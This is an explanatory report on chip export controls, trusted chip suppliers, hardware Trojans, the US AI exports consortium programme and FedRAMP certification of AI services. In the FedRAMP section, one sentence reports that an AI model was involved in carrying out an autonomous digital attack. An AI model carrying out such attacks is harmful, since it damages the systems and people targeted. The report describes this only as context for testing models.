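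Authorised status is the provisional version. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also agree to give the fabricator information for BIS. The fabricator fills in a know-your-customer questionnaire, and no official examines the designer in advance. The questionnaire covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether its name matches any US blacklist, and whether the deal looks odd, for example because the final destination is a freight forwarder or the buyer seems to be overpaying. If an answer is worrying, the fabricator must investigate before going ahead.

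Every quarter the fabricator sends BIS the questionnaire, along with the name of each product and the number sold. Reports are due a month after the quarter ends, so BIS might not hear until the end of May about a chip that TSMC shipped on 1 February. BIS put the burden on fabricators because only a handful can make AI chips, while there are far more designers and packagers. A fabricator loses a sale if it finds something wrong. But it also learns things about a customer that BIS would struggle to find out, and after the Huawei affair it has good reason to fear being fooled again.

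Authorised status for chip designers was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. Six days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a designer remains authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after it applied. Designers therefore gain a little time by applying later. Authorised status lasts until 30 March 2027 for a designer that applies on 1 October 2026, and until 29 June 2027 for one that applies on 31 December. BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

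The 180-day limit on provisional status makes sense as a way to stop companies from keeping that status indefinitely, but an honest designer could lose it just because BIS takes longer than that to review its application.

Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised under these tests because it was headquartered in China, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count from a trusted packager. A customer planning to send bare chips to Huawei for packaging could not have supplied that count. A front company in Taiwan with well-hidden owners would have had a better chance of passing, because it could have claimed authorised status until TSMC or BIS found out who owned it.

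### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

The January 2025 foundry rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned in May 2025. After that, a fabricator might still have to presume that a chip was an AI chip, but for many destinations this no longer meant it needed a licence. In November 2026 BIS added a worldwide licence requirement to the foundry rule itself. According to the National Law Review, a fabricator or packager now needs a licence to ship a controlled AI chip anywhere if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

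BIS also closed the two transistor-count routes to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or a country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. A German company's design office in Malaysia therefore loses the routes, even though its parent could still use them. The National Law Review interprets this as an attempt to stop foreign foundries from making Chinese-designed chips, which had been one of three ways for a Chinese company to get computing power it could not buy directly.

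The table shows where this leaves a designer whose owners are in the same country as its headquarters.

| Designer's country | Approved status | Authorised status | Transistor-count routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | May apply | Available, provisionally | Open |
| Israel | May apply | Not available | Uncertain |
| Malaysia | May apply | Not available | Closed |
| China | Not eligible | Not available | Closed |

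Two hypothetical start-ups, one in Tel Aviv and one in Hsinchu, Taiwan, show how a chip designer's location can determine whether TSMC needs a licence. Neither has Chinese owners or is on the approved list. Each wants TSMC to make an AI chip that exceeds the US performance limits and has 60 billion transistors and HBM. If the Taiwanese start-up supplies the required information, and TSMC fills in the questionnaire and reports the sales, the chips can leave the factory without a licence under the foundry provision. The Israeli start-up cannot use this route. Holland & Knight point out that Israel is outside the groups whose designers can be authorised, so its companies face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. The Israeli chip also cannot qualify by transistor count, because 60 billion is twice the limit. TSMC therefore needs a licence even to send the chips to Tel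 Aviv.

Both companies can apply for approved status, and the committee may find them equally trustworthy. But while they wait for a decision, the Taiwanese company can keep receiving chips for up to 180 days, whereas the Israeli one needs a licence. For a start-up with enough money to last a year, this difference could matter more than the final decision.

If the two companies had instead designed a car processor with 12 billion transistors, the Taiwanese company could have TSMC package it and vouch for the transistor count. The Israeli company's position is less clear. Israel is in Country Group D:4, which suggests that the routes are closed to it. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary says the change applies to designers in places where AI chips need a licence, and BIS exempted Israel from that requirement in its 2023 chip rule. A careful fabricator would ask BIS before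 shipping.

The effects reached ordinary electronics within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the affected products included phone processors and self-driving chips, and that many young Asian companies would suffer. The suspicion of 16-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. In November, many designers of harmless chips lost the easiest way to prove their chips harmless. A Chinese maker of television chips cannot become approved or authorised however good its record, so it has to rely on licences or, as Tom's Hardware describes, find an approved designer to certify the chip's performance.

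### Selling H200-class chips to China

A seller needs a licence to supply an openly Chinese buyer with a chip that is openly an AI chip. Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would almost always have refused one. BIS now offers case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies comfortably. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but its TPP, which the National Law Review calculates as 20,919, is less than half a per cent below the limit.

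The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot use this path for a chip it designs later for the Chinese market.

The rule's 50% volume limit lets NVIDIA send up to half a million H200s to China if it has delivered a million for use in the United States, so Chinese buyers can have at most a third of the combined total. The limit applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales to China do not use up NVIDIA's allowance. Because the limit also grows with American sales, it does not fix the amount of computing power China may acquire.

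The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The order book is fairly good evidence on delays. Factory capacity is harder to assess, because someone has to judge what a production line in Taiwan would have been making if it were not making H200s. BIS plans to check the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

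The Chinese recipient must describe its physical security and customer screening. The application must list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Military uses remain forbidden. These promises resemble those BIS sought from data centre operators elsewhere, but they are harder to check because American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China.

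The policy is stricter for Chinese companies outside China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Thailand, BIS still presumes it will deny a licence, as it does for chips shipped to China from a third country. Only exports from the United States qualify for the more lenient policy, which ensures that the chips pass through a place where an American laboratory can test them.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. In February 2026 NVIDIA told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. US law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders depend on company statements like this one to follow the trade. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it can block sales that Washington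 has licensed.

### What the laboratory test can establish

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chip's specifications, including its total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of its links to other chips. Because performance can be measured, this check is a good defence against sellers that label a faster chip as a slower one.

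Because the laboratory may test only a sample, the protection depends on the sample's size. If one chip in ten in a large batch is faster than the seller claims, a random sample of 20 would miss all the faster chips about 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). If only one in a hundred is faster, a sample of that size would miss them all 82% of the time. This is probably tolerable for export control, since a few faster chips would not change what China can do, and a seller that swapped enough chips to matter would very likely be caught.

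A chip could also pass without any cheating and become faster later. If the manufacturer limited its speed with software rather than in the circuits, the laboratory measures the slower speed, and someone in China might find a way to remove the limit. BIS makes the applicant explain any changes to the model's specifications since launch, which gives the laboratory a hint about where to look.

The test cannot show anything about the buyer. A genuine H200 may go to the data centre named on the licence or to a military laboratory. Measuring a chip's speed also cannot show whether it does anything else, which is the Defense Department's main concern.

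### The Defense Department's trusted suppliers

Military equipment contains many custom chips, and an enemy who altered one might make a missile fail or a radio leak its codes. The Defense Department therefore requires the custom military chips in its important systems to come from suppliers accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), one of the department's laboratories.

DMEA examines how a supplier protects a chip from design to delivery. The supplier must show who can reach the design files and wafers, how it tracks each item between steps, and how it would prevent or notice an unauthorised change. Its facility also needs a government security clearance, and the officials who grant it look into foreign ownership, control and influence. DMEA accredits suppliers for particular services, such as design, fabrication, packaging or testing. Roughly 80 suppliers have held accreditation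 in recent years, though many do not fabricate chips.

This inspection goes much deeper than anything in the foundry rule, and it has been difficult to combine with modern technology. For about a decade the department depended on one company, IBM, for its most advanced trusted chips. IBM then handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that the department's future access to leading-edge chips was uncertain. Cost was part of the problem, because a leading-edge factory costs billions of dollars and the department buys too few chips to persuade a commercial manufacturer to arrange one around its security rules.

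GlobalFoundries remained a trusted supplier, but in 2018 it gave up developing 7-nanometre chips, the generation that TSMC was then starting to sell. By about 2020 some senior officials had concluded that the department should buy from the best commercial factories and check the chips themselves, an approach they called "zero trust". In 2023 the department signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion, so it is still paying for a secure source whose technology is several generations behind.

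The programme also does not cover most AI chips, because the requirement applies to chips made for a specific military use and general-purpose AI processors are commercial products. For example, the DMEA requirement does not apply if the department fills a data centre with NVIDIA processors made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

### Why ownership checks do not reveal a hidden alteration

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It might disable the chip on command, weaken its encryption or send out data. An ownership check can show a buyer who profits from a supplier and which government can give it orders, which helps to identify suppliers with a motive for sabotage. But one person with access to the design or the factory can insert a Trojan, and that person may work for a respectable company.

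Even the designer may not know whether a chip has been altered. A modern chip includes circuit blocks licensed from other companies, and the designer lays them out with other companies' software. The fabricator then turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon. Someone could make a change at any of these stages without owning shares in the company whose name is on the chip.

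Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a Trojan in a chip, because the saboteur can make it wait for a particular signal. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Until the right number arrives, the chip behaves normally, so it would pass a performance test like the one for H200s.

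Instead of testing a chip, a laboratory can grind it away layer by layer and compare photographs of the layers with the original design. This destroys the chip, so it works only on samples, and it requires a design file that the buyer may not have. Sabotage may also not be visible in the photographs. Georg Becker and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), showed how to sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors while leaving the wiring and layout unchanged. In one example, they weakened a random number generator, which encryption depends on, and it still passed its standard tests.

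DMEA's controls on access and handling matter more against this danger than its ownership checks, because they give a saboteur fewer chances. Buyers of commercial chips can instead be protected by taking their chips at random from a large run. If the run is a million chips, a saboteur at the factory cannot know which ones a buyer will get and would have to alter all of them, and any other customer might then notice.

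Buyers may also distrust the manufacturer's own government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. A certificate from an American laboratory will do little to reassure a Chinese buyer that doubts that denial, especially if the laboratory has only measured the chip's speed.

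## Who may join a government-backed AI export consortium?

The American AI Exports Program, which grew out of President Trump's 2025 executive order on AI exports, examines teams of companies instead of one company at a time. Each team, or consortium, puts together everything a foreign buyer would need to run AI systems, from chips to finished applications. If the Commerce Department approves ("designates") the package, American officials include it in a menu they offer to foreign governments and companies. Commerce now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, following a September 2026 order that changed the government's vocabulary.

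The U.S. Department of Commerce's web page *AI Consortia* says that companies outside the programme may export under the ordinary rules and use Commerce's usual services for exporters. Membership therefore gives a company preferential treatment rather than permission to sell. It could still matter a lot to a small company, since a foreign ministry choosing among the programme's offers may never consider a supplier outside it.

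### The five layers of a package

The rules for the first round are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The agency, which is part of Commerce, took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that does not need to have a buyer yet. It must offer products or services in five layers:

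- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for use in models
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

The package must cover all five layers even if every customer buys only two or three. Commerce intends to interpret the layers broadly, but a company that makes only labelling software still cannot apply without partners for the other layers. Its rivals and customers therefore have some influence over whether it can join.

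In each layer, the company that supplies the most by value must be a member of the consortium. Consortia measure value by the factory price of goods and the contract price of services. Suppose five companies share $100 million of data work, with contracts worth $40 million, $25 million, $15 million, $12 million and $8 million. Only the $40 million company has to join, so non-members could supply 60% of the layer.

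A consortium may have any number of members, and one company can cover several layers. On a plain reading, a very large technology company could be the biggest supplier in all five layers and form a consortium of one. Companies may also join several consortia at once, which gives a small supplier more than one chance to find a team.

In its *FAQs*, the U.S. Department of Commerce says it expects consortium members to have agreements with one another. It encourages but does not require applicants to describe those agreements or provide other evidence that the listed members have agreed to take part.

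### The anchor member and foreign companies

Every consortium has an anchor member, which assembles the team, submits the proposal and deals with the government. An anchor must meet three conditions:

- It affirms that it has sold products or services internationally and can manage delivery in several countries.
- It is an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it has no foreign ultimate parent.
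- It is not based in a country of concern, and neither the government of such a country nor a company or citizen from one holds a majority of its shares or votes.

Samsung's American subsidiary could not be an anchor because its ultimate parent is South Korean. A start-up incorporated in Delaware and run from Texas would meet the nationality condition but would still be ineligible if a Chinese citizen owned 60% of it.

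The call takes its definition of "country of concern" from the 2026 defence authorisation act. The law firm Pillsbury lists six countries: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro's government, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, another legal summary, names only China. The longer list is safer for applicants to follow. The November 2026 chip rule restricts many more countries, including Belarus.

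Ordinary members may be foreign, but not from a country of concern. The ownership test applies only to majority stakes, so a Chinese investor with 49% of a cybersecurity company would not automatically disqualify it, though officials could still object on national security grounds. The programme is stricter about AI models, which must usually belong to majority American-owned companies.

Commerce may let a foreign company be the largest hardware supplier or provide the model only "in exceptional cases", if it decides that the package advances the American national interest. The foreign company then becomes a National Champion Enterprise, and the consortium may sell that package only in the company's home country. A French developer could therefore provide the model in a package for France, with an American company as the formal anchor, but the consortium could not offer that package to Germany.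 Commerce presumably included the exception because some governments want a local company to share in any large AI project.

A National Champion Enterprise in the call for proposals is always a foreign company, but news reports have used a similar phrase for American companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce was about to choose more than two dozen American "national champions". The benefits it described match those of the exports programme, so the Journal was probably describing the same scheme.

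### How much of the hardware is American?

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States. American inputs, assembly and services associated with the manufacturing count toward that share. Applicants must make "reasonable efforts" to work it out.

AI chips make this difficult because they are expensive and are often designed in the United States but made in Taiwan. The table shows an invented export package with $1 billion of hardware, in which Taiwanese factories make and package all the AI chips. None of the chips' price counts as US content in the middle column, while half of it counts in the last column as American design work.

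| Hardware | Value ($ million) | US content, no credit for chip design | US content, with credit for chip design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Servers and storage | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Networking | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooling and power equipment | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 580 (58%) |

The same hardware falls far short of 51% under one method and passes easily under the other. The call does not settle whether design counts. The definition concerns manufacturing, which suggests that design should not count, but an applicant could argue that designing a chip is a service associated with making it.

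If design does not count, the consortium needs another $230 million of American content. It could get this by buying a little over 38% of its chips, by value, from suppliers that make them entirely in the United States. A chip fabricated in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan would count only in part.

A cheaper approach is to make the package bigger. If the consortium added $470 million of wholly American cooling equipment and other data centre hardware, the US share would rise to 750/1,470, or 51%, even if the chips came from the same places. The customer would have to want all that equipment, but a pre-set consortium applies before it has a customer.

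Commerce may ask a consortium below 51% to adjust its package, or designate the package anyway, because the call does not automatically disqualify a proposal that misses the presumption. Reaching 51% does not guarantee designation. The share measures the benefit to American industry much better than it measures security. A chip from an American factory would raise the share and one from Taiwan would lower it, whether or not the chip had been altered.

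### The review

Commerce plans to take up to 14 business days to check that the proposal is complete. It then aims to decide within 60 calendar days, after consulting the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Departments of State, Energy and War (formerly Defense).

Officials judge whether each proposal is in the national interest. They consider whether it follows the programme's rules and advances the aims of the executive order, as well as its cybersecurity and its risks to national security. They have no fixed scoring formula and can weigh these considerations differently for each proposal. Commerce undertook to designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest, rather than a set number.

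Commerce gives applicants some guidance on what it wants. They must name a target country or region and the foreign competitors there. A proposal is generally stronger if buyers in that market already want AI systems and American support could persuade them not to buy from a country of concern. A proposal for Kenya might therefore do better if a Chinese company were bidding for the same work.

The security part of the application is much lighter than it was for the Data Center VEU, under which operators described how each site was protected and officials could inspect it. A consortium describes its privacy and security measures and the standards they follow, such as the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The call does not provide for inspections, which is understandable when nobody has chosen a site. Commerce calls the packages on its menu "vetted",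 but without inspections the vetting is mainly a review of paperwork.

### What does designation bring?

A designated package receives one or more of these benefits, when officials think it is in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign officials and support in pursuing particular deals
- a place at the programme's events
- priority in the review of related export licence applications
- priority referrals to federal agencies that provide finance

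Consortia could request specific types of support in their proposals, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The finance agencies still apply their own lending standards. Commerce does not guarantee finance or an export licence, or promise to argue for a consortium in any specific way. A foreign buyer may choose another package, and Commerce may support a competitor, including one outside the programme.

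The limits on licensing became more important on 16 November 2026, when Commerce announced both the first designated consortia and its new chip rule. A consortium that wants to sell advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre still needs a licence, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may review its application sooner. According to BIS, the rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the five that now need licences because of diversion risk. A consortium's target market could therefore become subject to licensing after Commerce has approved its package. Priority also becomes less valuable as more applicants receive it, and Commerce has set no limit on their number.

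### Subcontractors that consortia need not name

Under the call, companies from countries of concern may not take part as members, subcontractors or local implementation partners, which install and maintain the systems in the buyer's country. But consortia have to identify subcontractors and local partners that are not members only where this is needed to calculate the American share of the hardware.

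A later passage narrows this gap. For the hardware, data and applications layers, the proposal must describe how the work will be done, including by the two largest suppliers that are not members. In the $100 million data example, the consortium would list the $40 million member and describe the suppliers with contracts worth $25 million and $15 million. It would not have to name the other two, which together do $20 million of the work. If one of them belonged to a company in Shenzhen, the consortium would be breaking the rules, but officials would not have a name in the proposal to check.

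The requirement to describe the next two suppliers does not apply to the model and security layers. A consortium could hire a small company to monitor its customers' security logs without naming it in the proposal. This omission is strange because a contractor's fee is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A company paid $2 million to administer a government's AI systems may have access to far more sensitive information than one that sells $50 million of cables.

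Applicants must disclose any product or service in the hardware layer that comes from a company located in, or controlled by, a country of concern. This seems to conflict with the ban on subcontractors from those countries, since there would be nothing to disclose if such companies could not take part. Commerce may regard a Chinese company that only sells standard parts as a supplier instead of a subcontractor, but the call defines neither term. A consortium that buys Chinese fibre-optic parts for its servers would be wise to ask Commerce how it classifies the seller.

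The names are missing for a practical reason: a consortium with no customer in Kenya cannot know which Kenyan company will install its equipment, so descriptions of local partners are optional. Commerce could have required the names later, before officials promoted a particular deal, but the call includes no such step. Commerce may still ask for them in its guidance to successful applicants. Some would also appear in an export licence application, though a small software or security contractor might not.

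For now Commerce relies largely on what the consortium tells it. The FAQs give one example of noncompliance, a consortium that is "unable to affirm that the proposal meets ownership requirements". An anchor would have to check its subcontractors to affirm this honestly, but officials would have trouble spotting one that carelessly skipped the check.

### The first 33 consortia

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce designated 33 of the proposed consortia in November. Its timetable allows 60 days for a decision once a proposal is complete, so a complete proposal filed on the last day should have received a decision by about 19 September, eight weeks before the announcement. Commerce may have told some applicants before the announcement, and any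 proposal that was incomplete when filed would have had a later decision date.

Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that the 33 consortia have only 19 different anchors. Foreign buyers therefore have fewer independent choices than the number of consortia suggests. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

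The business software company Salesforce leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's package, which shows how much one company can supply. The package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's own cloud architecture, and uses its Agentforce platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Informatica handles data governance, and the models come from both Salesforce and other developers.

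Commerce may still be reviewing some of the other 45 applications, and unsuccessful applicants can submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of the changes. The 42% success rate is therefore provisional and gives little idea of how strict the test is.

Commerce's published reasons for rejecting a proposal include problems with ownership, weak cybersecurity and a poor fit with the executive order's aims. Commerce may also reject a consortium if people associated with a member are under criminal investigation over export controls, even if prosecutors have not charged anyone. This is a useful safeguard because a company whose owners raise no concerns can still employ someone who smuggles chips.

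Excluded companies seem to have said little in public, and any that plan to apply again have reason to stay quiet. Most of the criticism has come from outside observers. Before the deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as "economic statecraft" rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

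The first list partly supports this criticism. Foreign governments already know Microsoft and IBM well, and Salesforce claims that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would be easier to defend if it helped companies win contracts that they would otherwise have lost to Chinese competitors. It is too early to tell whether it will, because designation does not guarantee sales and the consortia have had only a few weeks to find customers.

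### On-demand consortia and deals between governments

Companies pursuing a particular foreign deal have a second route, the "on-demand" consortium, which needs to cover only the layers the deal requires. Commerce said applications would open on 30 November 2026. According to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an account of the announcement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, on-demand consortia can receive the same kinds of support as pre-set ones, including priority for licences and finance.

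This should help specialist companies. A labelling company could join a chip designer to bid for a contract without first finding someone to supply applications and security. Commerce would also have less reason to let consortia leave subcontractors unnamed, because a consortium with a known buyer can usually name them.

Foreign buyers do not have to use either type of consortium. Governments with enough money and influence can negotiate directly with Washington. In November 2026, for example, the United States agreed with Qatar to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The menu is likely to be more useful to governments that lack a special relationship with the United States or do not know which American companies to approach.

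States can also join their own group, the US-led Pax Silica, which is meant to secure AI supply chains. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme, apparently under the Pax Silica name, to speed up trade in AI-related materials with American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Pax Silica does not seem to have a public admission test as specific as the one for consortia, so a country that wants to join has to rely mainly on diplomacy. The call for proposals also gives companies no credit for coming from a member state. A Japanese chip company still counts as foreign, cannot be an anchor, and needs an exception if it would be the largest hardware supplier in a package.

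## How do governments that buy or import AI decide which suppliers to trust?

Governments that export AI worry about where the technology will end up, but a government that buys AI has more reason to worry that a supplier or the supplier's government could read its data or switch the service off. The United States relies mostly on security accreditation for the cloud services its agencies use. France and the European Commission also consider who owns a supplier and whose laws it must obey. China favours domestic products, and the United States bans some Chinese AI from its systems regardless of how well it might do in a security test.

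### One supplier's route through FedRAMP

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that in autumn 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first supplier to earn a "Class C" certification under the full version of a faster process called 20x.

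A supplier starts by choosing a class. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Classes B, C and D replaced the old low, moderate and high "impact levels", which reflect how much harm a breach would do. Class A is a new entry level for suppliers that plan to move up later.

The supplier then has to show that its service is secure. Under the older process, Rev5, a moderate-level service needed a federal agency to sponsor it and more than 325 security controls, in areas such as encryption and incident response, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*. Under 20x, Perplexity had to meet Key Security Indicators, which measure results. For example, a supplier might provide automated data on how many staff accounts require a second form of identification, instead of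 describing its login policy over several pages. *Time for a Change*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that suppliers now largely define and justify their own security methods. This suits unusual products but makes the assessor's judgement more important.

The supplier hires and pays an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises. FedRAMP reviews the resulting package and decides whether to certify the service. Each agency must still issue its own authorisation to operate before using the service. GSA and the Department of Agriculture may now use Perplexity's service. An agency cannot easily demand more security than FedRAMP does. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the 2026 rules, an agency could add requirements only if its head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need".

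After certification, the supplier has to keep sending agencies security data such as vulnerability scans. From January 2027, an independent assessor must also cover every Key Security Indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). FedRAMP also tests whether suppliers read their messages, and FedRAMP (2026) explains that its notices about a government emergency directive in 2025 failed to reach suppliers because of badly maintained inboxes.

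Agencies do not always read what suppliers send them. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Some agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the supplier's reports. Eight systems cannot represent the whole government, but GAO found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023.

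### Time, cost and numbers

FedRAMP now approves suppliers much faster than it used to. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that approvals had been taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. By June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) was reporting 30 days or less from submission to authorisation, not counting the months a supplier may spend preparing. Perplexity is a more recent example. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 31 August as the opening date for Class C applications under 20x, and Perplexity's listing has a status date of 28 October. If the company applied after the opening, FedRAMP took at most 58 days.

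Approvals have also increased. FedRAMP approved just over 350 services in its first 13 years, then 144 in fiscal year 2025 alone, according to its own history. The total reached 500 shortly before the new rules came out in June 2026, as MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported. By early November, seven services had Class A certifications under 20x, another 12 had pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14 had them at Class C. Nearly 100 products had started the process.

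FedRAMP achieved this with far fewer people. Its director said that its $22 million budget had been halved and its staff had fallen from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Automation and simpler paperwork may explain some of the improvement. But a programme can also approve more services by examining each one less closely, and the number of approvals doesn't show whether that happened.

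Nobody has good figures on the cost of FedRAMP certification. In January 2024 GAO collected estimates from agencies and suppliers that ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they counted different things. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (January 2026) said the programme had "no insight" into what assessors charge and proposed making assessors and their customers report it. FedRAMP dropped the plan a month later, according to its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether 20x has made certification cheaper for a small AI company.

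### How FedRAMP treats AI services

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritise AI services. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list. According to FedRAMP, the service guaranteed to keep customers' data separate, had the features large organisations need, and was in demand from more than five major agencies. Suppliers on the list received extra help before submitting and did not have to meet the usual deadline. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) adds that AI suppliers would no longer need a sponsoring agency.

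The fast track was slower than planned. OpenAI aimed to have ChatGPT authorised at the low level by early November 2025, but at the end of December, after a long government shutdown, GSA still expected to complete its first three prioritised AI services in January. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B, while Anthropic had a product going through the process.

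FedRAMP certifies the cloud service rather than the model inside it. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that federal agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. Good encryption and access controls protect an agency's files from outsiders whichever model the service runs, but they provide much less assurance about what a new model will do with files the agency has let it open. An agency that wants to know this has to test the model separately.

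Since 2 November 2026, the public listing for each product has shown which outside services it depends on and whether FedRAMP has certified them, according to FedRAMP (2026). This helps buyers of AI products because a company may build a search tool or assistant on a model that another company hosts.

### Microsoft's GCC High

ProPublica used internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews to reconstruct how FedRAMP approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for highly sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorised GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product went to FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Since GCC High contained many services, they suggested that Microsoft start with email.

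FedRAMP's reviewers never got diagrams with enough detail, even for email. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new team reopened the review in 2024 but got through only two of the services, email and Teams. It found basic problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

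FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report warning agencies of unknown risks. The reviewers explained in their summary that refusing would affect several agencies already using the product.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. Its representative also argued that FedRAMP had never published a standard for the diagrams. That complaint about the process is fair, but former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided the same level of detail. The lack of a standard also does not explain why FedRAMP approved a product when its reviewers had not seen most of it.

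The independent assessors were not much help. A former reviewer said that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft, which was paying them. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and GSA denies that having companies pay their own assessors creates an inherent conflict of interest. Still, FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report concerns confidentially because it recognised that risk.

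The 20x process could help with part of this, because if a supplier needs no sponsor, FedRAMP can decide before any agency depends on the product. However, FedRAMP says that products with pilot certifications have already had "wide-scale usage across government", so it might find refusing them full certification as awkward as it found refusing GCC High. The supplier also still pays the assessor. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide, although many agencies lack the staff to make that decision properly.

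### Europe's tests of ownership and legal control

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs a cloud security qualification called SecNumCloud. Independent auditors check a supplier's technical security, much as FedRAMP's assessors do. Version 3.2, published in 2022, added conditions meant to protect customers from non-European laws. The supplier must be based in the European Union. No shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. They also may not veto the supplier's decisions or appoint most of its board.

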